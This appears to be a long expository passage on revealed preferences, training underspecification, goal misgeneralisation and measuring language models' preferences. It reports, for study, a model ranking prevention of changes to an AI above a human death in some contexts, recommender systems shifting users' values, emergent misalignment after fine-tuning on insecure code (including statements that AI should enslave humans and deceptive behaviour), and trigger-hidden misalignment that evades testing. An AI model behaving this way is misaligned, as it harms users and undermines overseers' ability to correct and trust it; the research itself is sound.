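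A similar condition applies to purchases. An economist can measure how a consumer's purchases of tea respond to the price of coffee when her income changes by just enough for her to afford her old bundle. If she maximises utility, her purchases of coffee respond equally to the price of tea under the same kind of income adjustment. The table of all such responses is also negative semidefinite, which implies that she never buys more of a good when its price rises and her income changes in this way. Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa proved the converse in 1971: under some regularity assumptions, demand with these two properties comes from maximising a utility function. Uzawa (1989) notes that Samuelson had already formulated the converse and suggested how to prove it.

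Symmetry also matters when an economist calculates a consumer's utility from her demand by moving prices to a reference level. If several prices have to change, symmetry ensures that the income the consumer needs to stay equally well off is the same whether the economist changes the price of tea or the price of coffee first. Hosoya points out that if the equations for this income have no consistent solution, the consumer's demand must violate the strong axiom.

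An observer who sees only one route could miss the problem. If the consumer buys the first good first, she pays 1 for each good, which fits the utility function x + y. If she buys the second good first, she pays 1 for it and then 2 for the first good, which fits x + y + xy. Both functions describe ordinary preferences, but each gives the wrong total for the other route.

### Habits and possessions

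The tenants and the consumer followed rules that never changed. But past events can also change what someone wants. In models of *habit formation*, how much of something a person wants depends on how much of it she has had before.

Suppose that at normal prices a coffee drinker buys one cup a day plus half her daily amount from the week before. She settles at two cups a day. During a one-week sale she drinks six a day, and when prices return to normal she drinks four a day, then three, then two and a half. Her prices and income are the same before and after the sale, so an observer who treats each week separately will find that she violates the weak axiom. An observer who arrived just after the sale would overestimate her long-run demand. The effect of the sale fades here, but in some models of addiction a temporary change can permanently raise a person's consumption.

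Owning something may change its value to the owner. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler tested this *endowment effect* in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990). In one experiment, they gave mugs, which cost $6 in the university shop, to half of 44 students and let the students trade. They handed out the mugs without regard to who liked them, so about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. In each of four rounds of trading, between one and four did. The median owner wanted at least $5.25 to sell, while the median non-owner would pay only $2.25 to $2.75. The students had earlier traded tokens with fixed cash values about as often as standard theory predicts, so the trading rules can't easily explain the result.

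Sellers might ask for more than buyers offer because owning a mug makes them slightly richer. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment with a third group, the choosers, who didn't own a mug but could choose to receive either one or money. Choosers and sellers therefore faced the same two outcomes, a mug or cash. The median chooser valued the mug at $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87 but far below the sellers' $7.12.

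It is less certain whether ownership changed the students' values. In 2005 Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found no such gap for mugs after training their subjects in the pricing procedure and letting them practise. Some of the original gap may therefore reflect misunderstanding or bargaining habits. Either way, an observer who had seen only sellers would have predicted the buyers' choices badly.

### Values that respond to what is on offer

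Whoever supplies the options can sometimes also influence the person choosing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person's *cognitive state*, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates an outcome, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and an AI system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

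In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob assigns a reward of −100 to exposure and 10 to being left alone. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who assigns 100 to exposure and −100 to being left alone. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. The table compares two policies over three steps, starting from the natural state.

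| Whose evaluation counts | Always do nothing | Always expose |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's in his natural state | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's as a conspiracy theorist | −300 | 300 |

A system that maximises the rewards Bob gives at the time will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to maximising reward in this way, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. The incentive to influence Bob depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and exposure earns 0, so exposure earns more only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. Planning less far ahead isn't a general solution, because clickbait, for instance, can get clicks immediately and lose the user's trust later.

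Always using Bob's initial evaluation avoids this result if he starts in his natural state, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one. It can also make a person unhappy, as in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there.

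Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of the cautious ones permits a policy only if the person, in every state she could reach, would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. For Bob, the only policy it permits is doing nothing. The same rule would stop an AI personal trainer from nudging Diana off the couch, because she dislikes being nudged when she is tired, even though she is glad of it once she has energy. Her example has exactly the same structure and numbers as Bob's. Many people would approve of the influence on Diana but not on Bob, so knowing all the rewards and how they change wouldn't settle which of a person's evaluations should count.

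Someone who met Bob after the exposure could record consistent choices and correctly predict his next click. The record wouldn't show that a different feed would have led to different choices, or that he had once wanted to avoid this one. *Values Shape Optimizers Shape Values* recommends studying values and the systems that optimise for them as a single system, in which each keeps changing the other.

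A learned reward can change without a change in values. A person who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, and someone who learns that a food is unhealthy may stop ordering it. Carroll and colleagues accept that many such cases shouldn't count as changes in preferences. They still include these cases in the cognitive state because methods for learning rewards usually can't tell them apart from changes in preferences, for much the same reasons that an observer struggles to tell values from beliefs.

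### Reflecting in a different order

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has some sympathy for the view that a person's real values are the ones she would hold after thinking carefully with all the relevant information, but he argues that such reflection may not have a single result. Reflection has to construct a coherent set of values from a jumble of beliefs, feelings and habits of thought, and the result may depend on which facts, arguments and experiences come first. If a person instead had a utility function written down inside her, she could learn more while keeping it fixed.

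One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose it would convert an altruist if she read it today, but wouldn't persuade her if she first spent a year caring for a sick friend. If she reads it first, she never volunteers to care for the friend. Both versions of her could learn all the same facts and still disagree about what matters, and each could think the other had missed something.

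A natural reply is that a person really values something only if she would end up valuing it whatever order she reflected in. This test may be enough for many decisions. For example, the altruist and the egoist may both want to avoid a painful illness, and a helper can act on that without knowing which of them she will become. Some disagreements may also disappear with more reflection, just as the coffee drinker returns to two cups a day however much she drank during the sale.

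The reply has a drawback similar to that of counting only preferences that hold in every frame. The more orders we consider, the fewer values hold in all of them, and the reply may not settle whether the person should care about strangers. We also have to decide which orders are legitimate, since a process that includes brainwashing could produce any values. Agreement between the remaining orders isn't always reassuring either. Carlsmith imagines machines that produce bliss so intense that their users regularly come to regard time in them as the highest good. If every complete reflection has to include trying the machine, every order may lead to the same conclusion. A person who now cares about other things could still reasonably ask whether she would have learned something from the machine or simply been changed by it.

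### Putting history into the description

The standard solution is to treat outcomes with different histories as different outcomes. A mug someone already owns is then a different option from a mug on offer, and six cups of coffee after a quiet week differ from six cups after a sale. Carroll and colleagues prove that this always works formally. Given any rule that scores whole histories, they construct an ordinary decision problem in which the state contains everything that has happened so far. The reward is zero until the last step, when the agent receives that history's score. A single fixed reward function then represents values that seemed to change.

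Like redescribing options, the repair can remove the inconsistency but leave us less able to predict choices. Suppose each of ten weeks is either a sale week or a normal week. There are 2,046 possible histories, counting those still in progress, and a shopper lives through ten of them. If every history can have its own utilities, her record gives us no basis for predicting her choices in the other 2,036. The construction also requires someone to choose the scoring rule first, so it can't settle which of Bob's evaluations should count.

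A short summary of history is more useful than a full record. For the coffee drinker, last week's consumption is enough. If an observer knows that her demand at normal prices is a constant plus a fixed share of last week's consumption, the observer can work out from the fall from six cups to four and then to three that the constant is one and the share is one half. The observer can then predict two and a half cups for the following week, and a different result would refute the model.

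The same three figures also fit the theory that her demand depends on how long ago the sale was, because her consumption and the time since the sale changed together. To tell the theories apart, the observer needs a different history, perhaps one in which she drinks no coffee for a week after the sale. The first theory predicts that she would then start again at one cup, whereas the second predicts three.

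Some path-dependent agents are easy to predict from their current situation. The tenant who compares flats on three criteria considers only her current favourite and the new flat, and the consumer's next payment depends only on how much she has of each good. An observer who knew their rules could forecast every step, even though no ranking of flats fits the tenant's choices and no ranking of goods and money fits the consumer's. If the observer counted history as part of the consumer's options, a utility function would fit her choices, but she would still have lost 0.6 to the trader. Whether she is worse off then depends on whether she cares about that history or the observer added it only to make her choices consistent.

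### Running the same agent more than once

An experimenter can't test these theories by returning a person to the moment before a sale. Putting her through both histories in turn doesn't help much, because she starts the second having already lived through the first. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler instead compared people who had been given a mug with people who hadn't. This can show the typical effect of owning a mug, but not what a particular owner would have paid if she had never received one.

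With software, an observer can compare histories more directly by saving a program's complete state and running copies from it through different histories. One copy might acquire the first good before the second, and another might acquire them in the opposite order. If the program makes random choices, the observer can repeat each history many times or use the same random numbers in both. The observer can also test a proposed summary by bringing two copies to the same summary through different histories and checking whether they behave alike from then on.

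These comparisons require control over everything that the program's history could affect. If the program keeps notes in an outside file, or another agent remembers what it did, restoring the program alone doesn't restore the starting conditions. There may also be too many histories to try, since even ten events can occur in 3,628,800 orders. Because the copies share a starting state, the comparisons reveal only the effects of later events. If training produced that state, the comparisons can't show what values a different order of training would have instilled.

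## Can the same observed behaviour come from training that instilled different values?

Training a neural network means adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until its outputs score well on a set of training cases. The score depends only on what the network does in those cases. If a developer rewards a network for taking the largest number from menus of numbers up to 10, the unbounded and peaked agents would both get perfect scores. More training on the same menus wouldn't turn one into the other, because neither makes a mistake for training to correct.

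When several rules fit the training cases equally well, which one the network learns depends on the training's *inductive bias*, its tendency to arrive at some rules rather than others. This bias can come from the network's structure, the method of adjusting its parameters or their starting values. The developer may not know which rules the bias favours until the network is given a menu that includes a 15.

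### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on new cases like those in the training data. They compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which can have many solutions. Developers usually check a model on cases they set aside at random from the training data, but this check can't distinguish between these models because they all pass it.

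D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a better-known problem, in which the data favour the wrong rule. For example, one model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information from the doctors' examinations, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse on those pictures. Retraining such a model should produce the same fault. When a training procedure is underspecified, retraining may produce a model with a different fault or none, and a model with a better rule needn't score any worse on cases like those it was trained on.

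To detect underspecification, researchers retrained models, changing only arbitrary details such as the *random seed*, which fixes the random choices made during training. They did this for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In each area, models with nearly equal scores on familiar cases scored differently on *stress tests*, which use inputs designed to probe a particular weakness.

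### One hundred copies of a language model

The clearest early demonstration used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) *fine-tuned* 100 copies of it, which means they trained the existing model further for a particular task, in this case judging whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started with the same BERT parameters and trained on the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting parameters of a small added component that produces the answer.

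On ordinary sentences, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that one sentence implies another if it contains all the other's words. This gives the wrong answer when word order matters. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

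| Test sentences | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 84% | 85% | 84% |
| Shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| Shortcut gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing would give 50% on every row except the first. The copy that scored 66% on swapped sentences had therefore learned something about word order that others hadn't, although it was far from reliable. Every copy failed on passive sentences. The training was consistent with both rules in each case, but inductive bias led all the copies to the same rule for passives, while the rule each copy learned for swaps depended on chance.

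Some variation between runs is measurement error, because any test contains a limited number of cases. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this error from real differences between runs by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another task. For the smaller model, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited test was 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation was real. McCoy and colleagues used the smaller size, but measurement error can't explain their result. Their scores on swapped sentences had a standard deviation of 17 points, which independent random errors could produce only on a test of fewer than ten sentences.

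Later work compared the parameters of the 100 copies. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues sorted the copies by whether one copy's parameters could be gradually changed into another's without passing through settings that do badly on the task. This gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their scores on the shortcut sentences. The copies that used grammar and those that relied on shared words had ended up in separate regions of parameter space.

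### The coin at the end of the level

When an agent acts over time, the wrong rule can look like a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines *goal misgeneralisation* as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to use them for something other than what training rewarded. In a *capability* failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or acts senselessly. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) expresses the definition in terms of two rewards. The policy is nearly optimal for both the intended reward R and some other reward R′ in the training environments, but in the new environments it is nearly optimal for R′ and not for R.

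In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Training with different random seeds gave the same result.

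An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often. Armstrong and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment and compared their agent with a simple policy that chose at random between moving right and jumping right. Over 50,000 levels, the trained agent got the coin 59.13% of the time and the simple policy 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and holes. In at least one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

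"Move right" and "go to the wall" also fit the training levels equally well. To find out which rule the agent followed, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But the training method uses a second network, the *critic*, which estimates future reward to guide changes to the policy. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on that estimate. The system therefore contained two proxies for the coin, one in its policy and another in its estimates of reward, and an observer who studied only one would misdescribe the other.

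Another of their experiments resembles the earlier red-door example. An agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked its way. Nothing in the training had made colour matter more than shape.

More varied training usually helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the failure much less common. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, agents that had seen the coin anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find it anywhere in the level. With both changes, going to the end missed the coin in some training levels.

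Such cases do not always stop training from instilling the wrong values. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner. The agent still used location as a guide unless this region was quite large, even though going to the corner sometimes missed the cheese in training. In another game, the agent used keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. It was trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests, where it usually collected every key before opening the last chests. Collecting keys was never a perfect substitute for opening chests. So training can instil values outside the compatible set if they are easier to learn and score nearly as well.

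Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity. Their method compares the training levels with some new levels that have no reward information, and produces two candidate rewards. One corresponded to reaching the end and the other to getting the coin. A person then looked at a picture representing each candidate and picked the right one. With that choice made, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of the two candidates without human input. The method was tested on only one game and needed someone who knew what the reward was meant to be. Some of the researchers worked for the company that owns the method.

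### The same code for a different reason

In the experiments so far, many rules would have produced the outputs that training rewarded. The wording of a request can also affect which rule a model learns from the same outputs. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) extends a result the team first reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with security flaws, without any warning. According to Nature Asia's press summary, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

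On tasks unrelated to code, the model also wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of these questions, whereas the original model never did. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means departing from the aims people intended the model to have.

In the control condition, the code was the same, but the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code didn't cause broad misalignment either, and that the misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

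Someone who saw only the code in the two sets of examples could not have predicted which model would recommend enslaving humanity. The requests explain why training on the same code might have different effects. Giving insecure code to someone who wants working code fits the rule "harm the user", while giving it to someone who asked for it fits "do what the user asks". Because the requests differed, the experiment doesn't show that identical training can instil different values. But the narrow rule "write insecure code" fits both sets of examples, and a model that learned only this rule from the first set would have answered unrelated questions as before.

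One proposed explanation is that the broad rule is easier to learn. According to Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues found that a general form of misalignment fitted the training examples better than a narrow one and was more robust to small changes in the model. If so, the training examples themselves slightly favoured the broad rule over the narrow one.

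It is less clear whether these models acquired new values. Even on questions selected to reveal the problem, most of GPT-4o's answers were not misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The researchers then took a pattern associated with honesty from the model before fine-tuning and added it to the fine-tuned model's internal activity. The rate fell to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another, and the model scored higher on a test of honesty than it had originally. This suggests the fine-tuning left the model's representation of honesty in place but changed how much influence it had.

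A harmful rule can also remain hidden. When Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only if a certain trigger appeared in the request, the models became misaligned only when the trigger was present. An observer who didn't know the trigger could run many tests without finding anything wrong. In 2026 Jan Dubiński and colleagues reported that common interventions can similarly hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only in certain contexts.

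### Does the path of training matter?

If several rules fit the training cases, the order of learning might determine which one a model adopts. Suppose a BERT copy first learns to look for shared words. This gives the right answer for most sentences, so few errors remain to push the copy towards learning grammar. A copy that learned some grammar first might never rely so heavily on shared words.

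In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. At one extreme, what a network learns early varies from run to run and then persists, so nobody can predict the final model without following the order in which it learns things. At the other extreme, the order doesn't matter, and later learning often replaces what came before. Hebbar and Hubinger say they are mostly agnostic about which is closer to the truth, and Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) treats both as plausible.

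Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, give evidence that the path matters little. They compare ordinary training with a procedure that has no path at all. It picks a network's parameters at random, discards the network unless it gets every training case right, and starts again. The probability that this procedure ends with a function f, given the training cases S, is

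P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

for any f that fits the cases. Here P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce f, and P(S) is the probability that they produce any function that fits. Suppose that one random network in a million has the unbounded agent's rule, one in 100 million has the peaked agent's, and no others fit the menus up to 10. The procedure will then return the unbounded rule 100 times out of 101.

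Random parameters are much more likely to produce simple functions than complicated ones. Mingard and colleagues tested whether ordinary training has the same bias. In one experiment, they trained a network up to a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images, and recorded how it labelled 100 others. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the results. Using a mathematical approximation, they estimated that random sampling would produce the same labellings most often, with similar probabilities. Changing the training method or its settings made only small differences.

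The two views make different predictions about repeated training.

| | The path matters a great deal | A bias towards simple functions dominates |
|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | Runs may end with very different rules | Runs end with the same few rules, in predictable proportions |
| Same cases in a different order | A different rule may win | The proportions stay about the same |
| Brief extra training early on | Can have a lasting effect | Has little effect if later training is the same |

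Variation between runs doesn't by itself show that the training path matters. If two rules were equally likely under random sampling, about half of the runs would end with each, whatever the order of the training cases. The 100 copies of BERT might be an example. McCoy and colleagues changed both the order of the examples and some of the starting parameters, so their results don't show how much each contributed. A better test would be to train many copies on one order and many on another, then compare how often the copies in each group learn each rule.

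The BERT results are compatible with those of Mingard and colleagues, who defined a function by its labels on 100 images from the same collection as the training images. They treated two networks that agreed on those images as the same function, even if the networks would have disagreed about digits in an unfamiliar style. The BERT copies also agreed closely on familiar sentences. Training may favour a few functions on familiar cases and still leave open what a network does on unfamiliar ones, which is what someone asking about its values wants to know.

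The CoinRun agents are better evidence for a strong bias, because different seeds led to the same wrong goal in unfamiliar levels. An earlier experiment by McCoy and colleagues suggests that the answer depends on the type of network. They trained 100 copies of each of six types on examples that fitted two different rules. In some types every copy learned the same rule, while in others some copies mostly followed one rule and some the other.

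Replies to Hebbar and Hubinger's post add mixed evidence on how much the path of training matters. Language models of many sizes develop *induction heads*, components that help to continue a repeated pattern, at around the same point in training. But *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) describes an "ossification" in which early training makes a model worse at learning from later data. One reply proposes studying path dependence in particular training processes instead of machine learning as a whole, so that developers could choose a process partly on that basis. Reinforcement learning may be especially path-dependent, because an agent's early behaviour determines which situations it learns from next.

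More recent work on emergent misalignment suggests that fine-tuning, at least, is strongly biased towards one solution. Soligo and colleagues reportedly found that different runs arrived at the same internal representation of general misalignment. But fine-tuning runs usually start from the same model, so they share most of their training history. If the original training made the broad rule easy to learn, a model with a different history might have learned the narrow one.

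A strong bias towards simplicity would make training more predictable, but not necessarily safer. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that, because human values are complicated, such a bias can lead training to a simple and dangerous alternative to what people intended. It cites a theory of learning in which a simpler model can be favoured over a more accurate one. Comparing runs would not reveal this fault, because every run would share it. Where the outcome depends more on the path training takes, comparing runs can at least show that the training did not fully determine the result. McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if they had repeated BERT's original training as well as its fine-tuning, but that would have required far more computation.

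## Do language models' preferences carry over from one context to another?

Every conversation with a language model can start from the same saved state, so a developer can ask the same question thousands of times and change only the surrounding text. Researchers first used this method to test whether a model's choices fit a single utility function. More recently, they have tested whether preferences measured in one context predict the model's choices in another.

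### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which the model would prefer. Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

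To turn these frequencies into utilities, they used a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome x varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so it chooses x over y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

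where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1, a mug 0.2 and an umbrella −0.4, each with a variance of 0.5. The language model then chooses the kayak over the mug 79% of the time and the mug over the umbrella 73% of the time. It should choose the kayak over the umbrella 92% of the time, and an experimenter can check this prediction against its answers.

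The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utilities to about 9,000 of these and tested them on other pairs. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the utilities predicted the more frequent choice in 92.0% of the test pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test also had preferences that a utility function fitted better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

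Like a GARP test on purchases, these results show that the answers follow a ranking, but not what the ranking is based on. A model that always chose the longer description would also produce a nearly perfect fit. Mazeika and colleagues changed the wording, the punctuation and the labels on the options, translated the questions into six other languages, and placed them after long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed much the same each time, which makes explanations like description length less likely.

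The 92.0% measures interpolation, because the test pairs combined outcomes that had already appeared in other pairs, in the same kind of question. An outcome that never appeared has no fitted utility. In a harder test, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time, so the utilities only partly carried over.

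### When the model always answers "A"

Some models choose the first option whichever outcome it contains. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when the amount was $1,000. The researchers conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference, and they count those answers as choosing each option half the time. Averaging the answers this way made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

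The averaging is reasonable for ranking outcomes, but the improved fit doesn't establish that the model is expressing indifference. The model would give the same answers if it had a habit of picking the first option when the choice was close. The fitted utilities also mispredict individual choices, because they imply that the model is equally likely to choose $3,000 or the car, when it takes whichever comes first. By contrast, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) counts cycles caused by the order of the options as real incoherence, on the grounds that choices that form a cycle are incoherent whatever the cause.

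### The same choice in a different task

The software logs were unrelated to the questions that followed them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead changed the task for which the model needed an answer. The task was to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and a fifth, neutral context had no task. The model could reason briefly before choosing A or B. Five models, ranging from a small Llama model to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices.

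In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were factual, such as which has the higher life expectancy. Trhlik and colleagues compared each model's choices on each question between every pair of contexts, making 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37% of all comparisons, and even on the factual questions they did so in 31%.

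They tested the effect of smaller changes on one of the Llama models. Rephrasing the question produced significant differences in 10% of comparisons, compared with 37% for changing the task. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, produced significant differences in 5%. About that many would look significant by chance alone, so temperature had no clear effect.

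All five models ranked countries of the Global South higher when writing a video script than they did on average, and countries of the Global North higher when they had no task. An earlier audit by Kerche and colleagues found that ChatGPT favours the Global North, but it used questions without a task, so it may have measured the bias near its strongest.

In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate set of utilities for each context to choices among 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money, animals saved and the shutdown of the AI. The rankings from two contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The average change was only 2.5 places, and the outcomes range from curing Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war, so the correlation stays high even if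 many neighbouring outcomes swap places.

Some of those swaps matter. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. A safety test that used only the neutral question would have missed this preference.

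More capable models were not more stable across contexts. Outcomes changed rank significantly in 33% of comparisons for Claude and 12% for the smallest Llama model, although the average change was about the same, at 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. Claude's answers were probably less noisy, which makes a change of a given size easier to detect. A model can therefore rank outcomes very consistently within each context and still rank them differently from one context to another.

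### Exchange rates

Researchers can also use fitted utilities to estimate how much of one good a model would give up for another. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about different quantities of each good and fitted the utility curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the quantity. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

Exchange rates between lives in different countries are sensitive to small changes in utility. Suppose that saving N lives has a utility of ln N in one country and ln N + 2.3 in another. One life in the second country is then worth e^2.3, or about ten, in the first. If the constant falls from 2.3 to 1.6, the rate halves to about five, although a life in the second country is still worth more. Utility differences are also hard to measure when a model always makes the same choice. If it chooses one outcome 20 times out of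 20, the experimenter can tell that the difference is large, but has to estimate its size from other, closer comparisons.

Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and calculated the ratio of utilities for every pair of outcomes. For the median pair, the largest ratio in the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. When they compared human lives with large sums of money, the ratio typically varied by a factor of 1.89. They conclude that the monetary value of a life can nearly double between contexts, but that would follow only if utility rose in proportion to money, and the logarithmic curves suggest that it doesn't. The amount of money valued the same as a life could change by much more or less than the ratio of utilities.

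Some of the variation must also be sampling error, which alone would make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest. Ratios are especially unstable when one of the utilities is close to zero, which may help explain why the ratio changed about 38-fold or more for the most variable 5% of pairs. These problems make the exact figures doubtful, but they also make it harder to treat any single exchange rate as a property of the model.

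### Two ways to ask for a price

Researchers can ask a model directly how much money something is worth, instead of inferring the amount from its choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such amounts agree with each other. It gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and asked what flights, apartments and hotel rooms were worth to that person, so the answers are the models' estimates of someone else's values.

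One type of question is how much a person would pay, at most, for a single item. Another is how much the second of two prices would have to change to make the person indifferent between the offers. Suppose a model's answers to the first type are $150 for one room and $180 for another, and the rooms cost $100 and $120. The person would gain $50 from the first room and $60 from the second, so the second price could rise by $10 before the person was indifferent. If the model's answer to the second type of question is $30, no single set of dollar values fits the answers to both types of question.

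Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the average answers. For every model, they rejected the hypothesis that one set of values explained all its answers. The two types of question gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, the model clearly favoured different offers depending on the type of question. The best single set of values typically differed from the average answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but by 19% to 45% for hotels.

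They also compared two offers through a third, adding up the price changes at each step. For a consumer with a utility function, the total shouldn't depend on the route, as in the earlier example of payments for small additions to a bundle. The total differed significantly from the direct answer in 6% of comparisons for the most consistent model and 69% for the least.

These disagreements are systematic, so more repetitions would not average them out. One possible cause is that when a question asks about a single item without giving a price, the model estimates the item's market price instead of what it is worth to the person the model is standing in for. People's answers also depend on how researchers ask about prices, but Ford and colleagues did not test people, so their results don't show whether models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.

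### Stated values and chosen actions

A *stated preference* is what someone says they prefer, as opposed to what their choices reveal. The answers Mazeika and colleagues collected are stated preferences, since the model never receives the options it is asked about, such as a kayak. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between stated and revealed preferences can depend on which answers the model is allowed to give.

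Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways for each of 24 models. The stated ranking came from asking the model which of two values it puts first. The revealed ranking came from 3,000 dilemmas in which the model chose between actions that served different values. Some versions required the model to choose one option, while others also let it answer that it preferred both equally or that it depends. The researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

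| Stated values | Choices in dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| must choose | must choose | varies widely between models |
| may be neutral | must choose | generally higher |
| may be neutral | may be neutral | near zero or negative for many models |

Letting Llama-3.1-405B give neutral answers about its values, then removing those answers, raised the correlation between its stated values and its choices in the dilemmas from about 0.2 to 0.7. This left only the comparisons in which the model stated a preference. Models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the questions about stated values.

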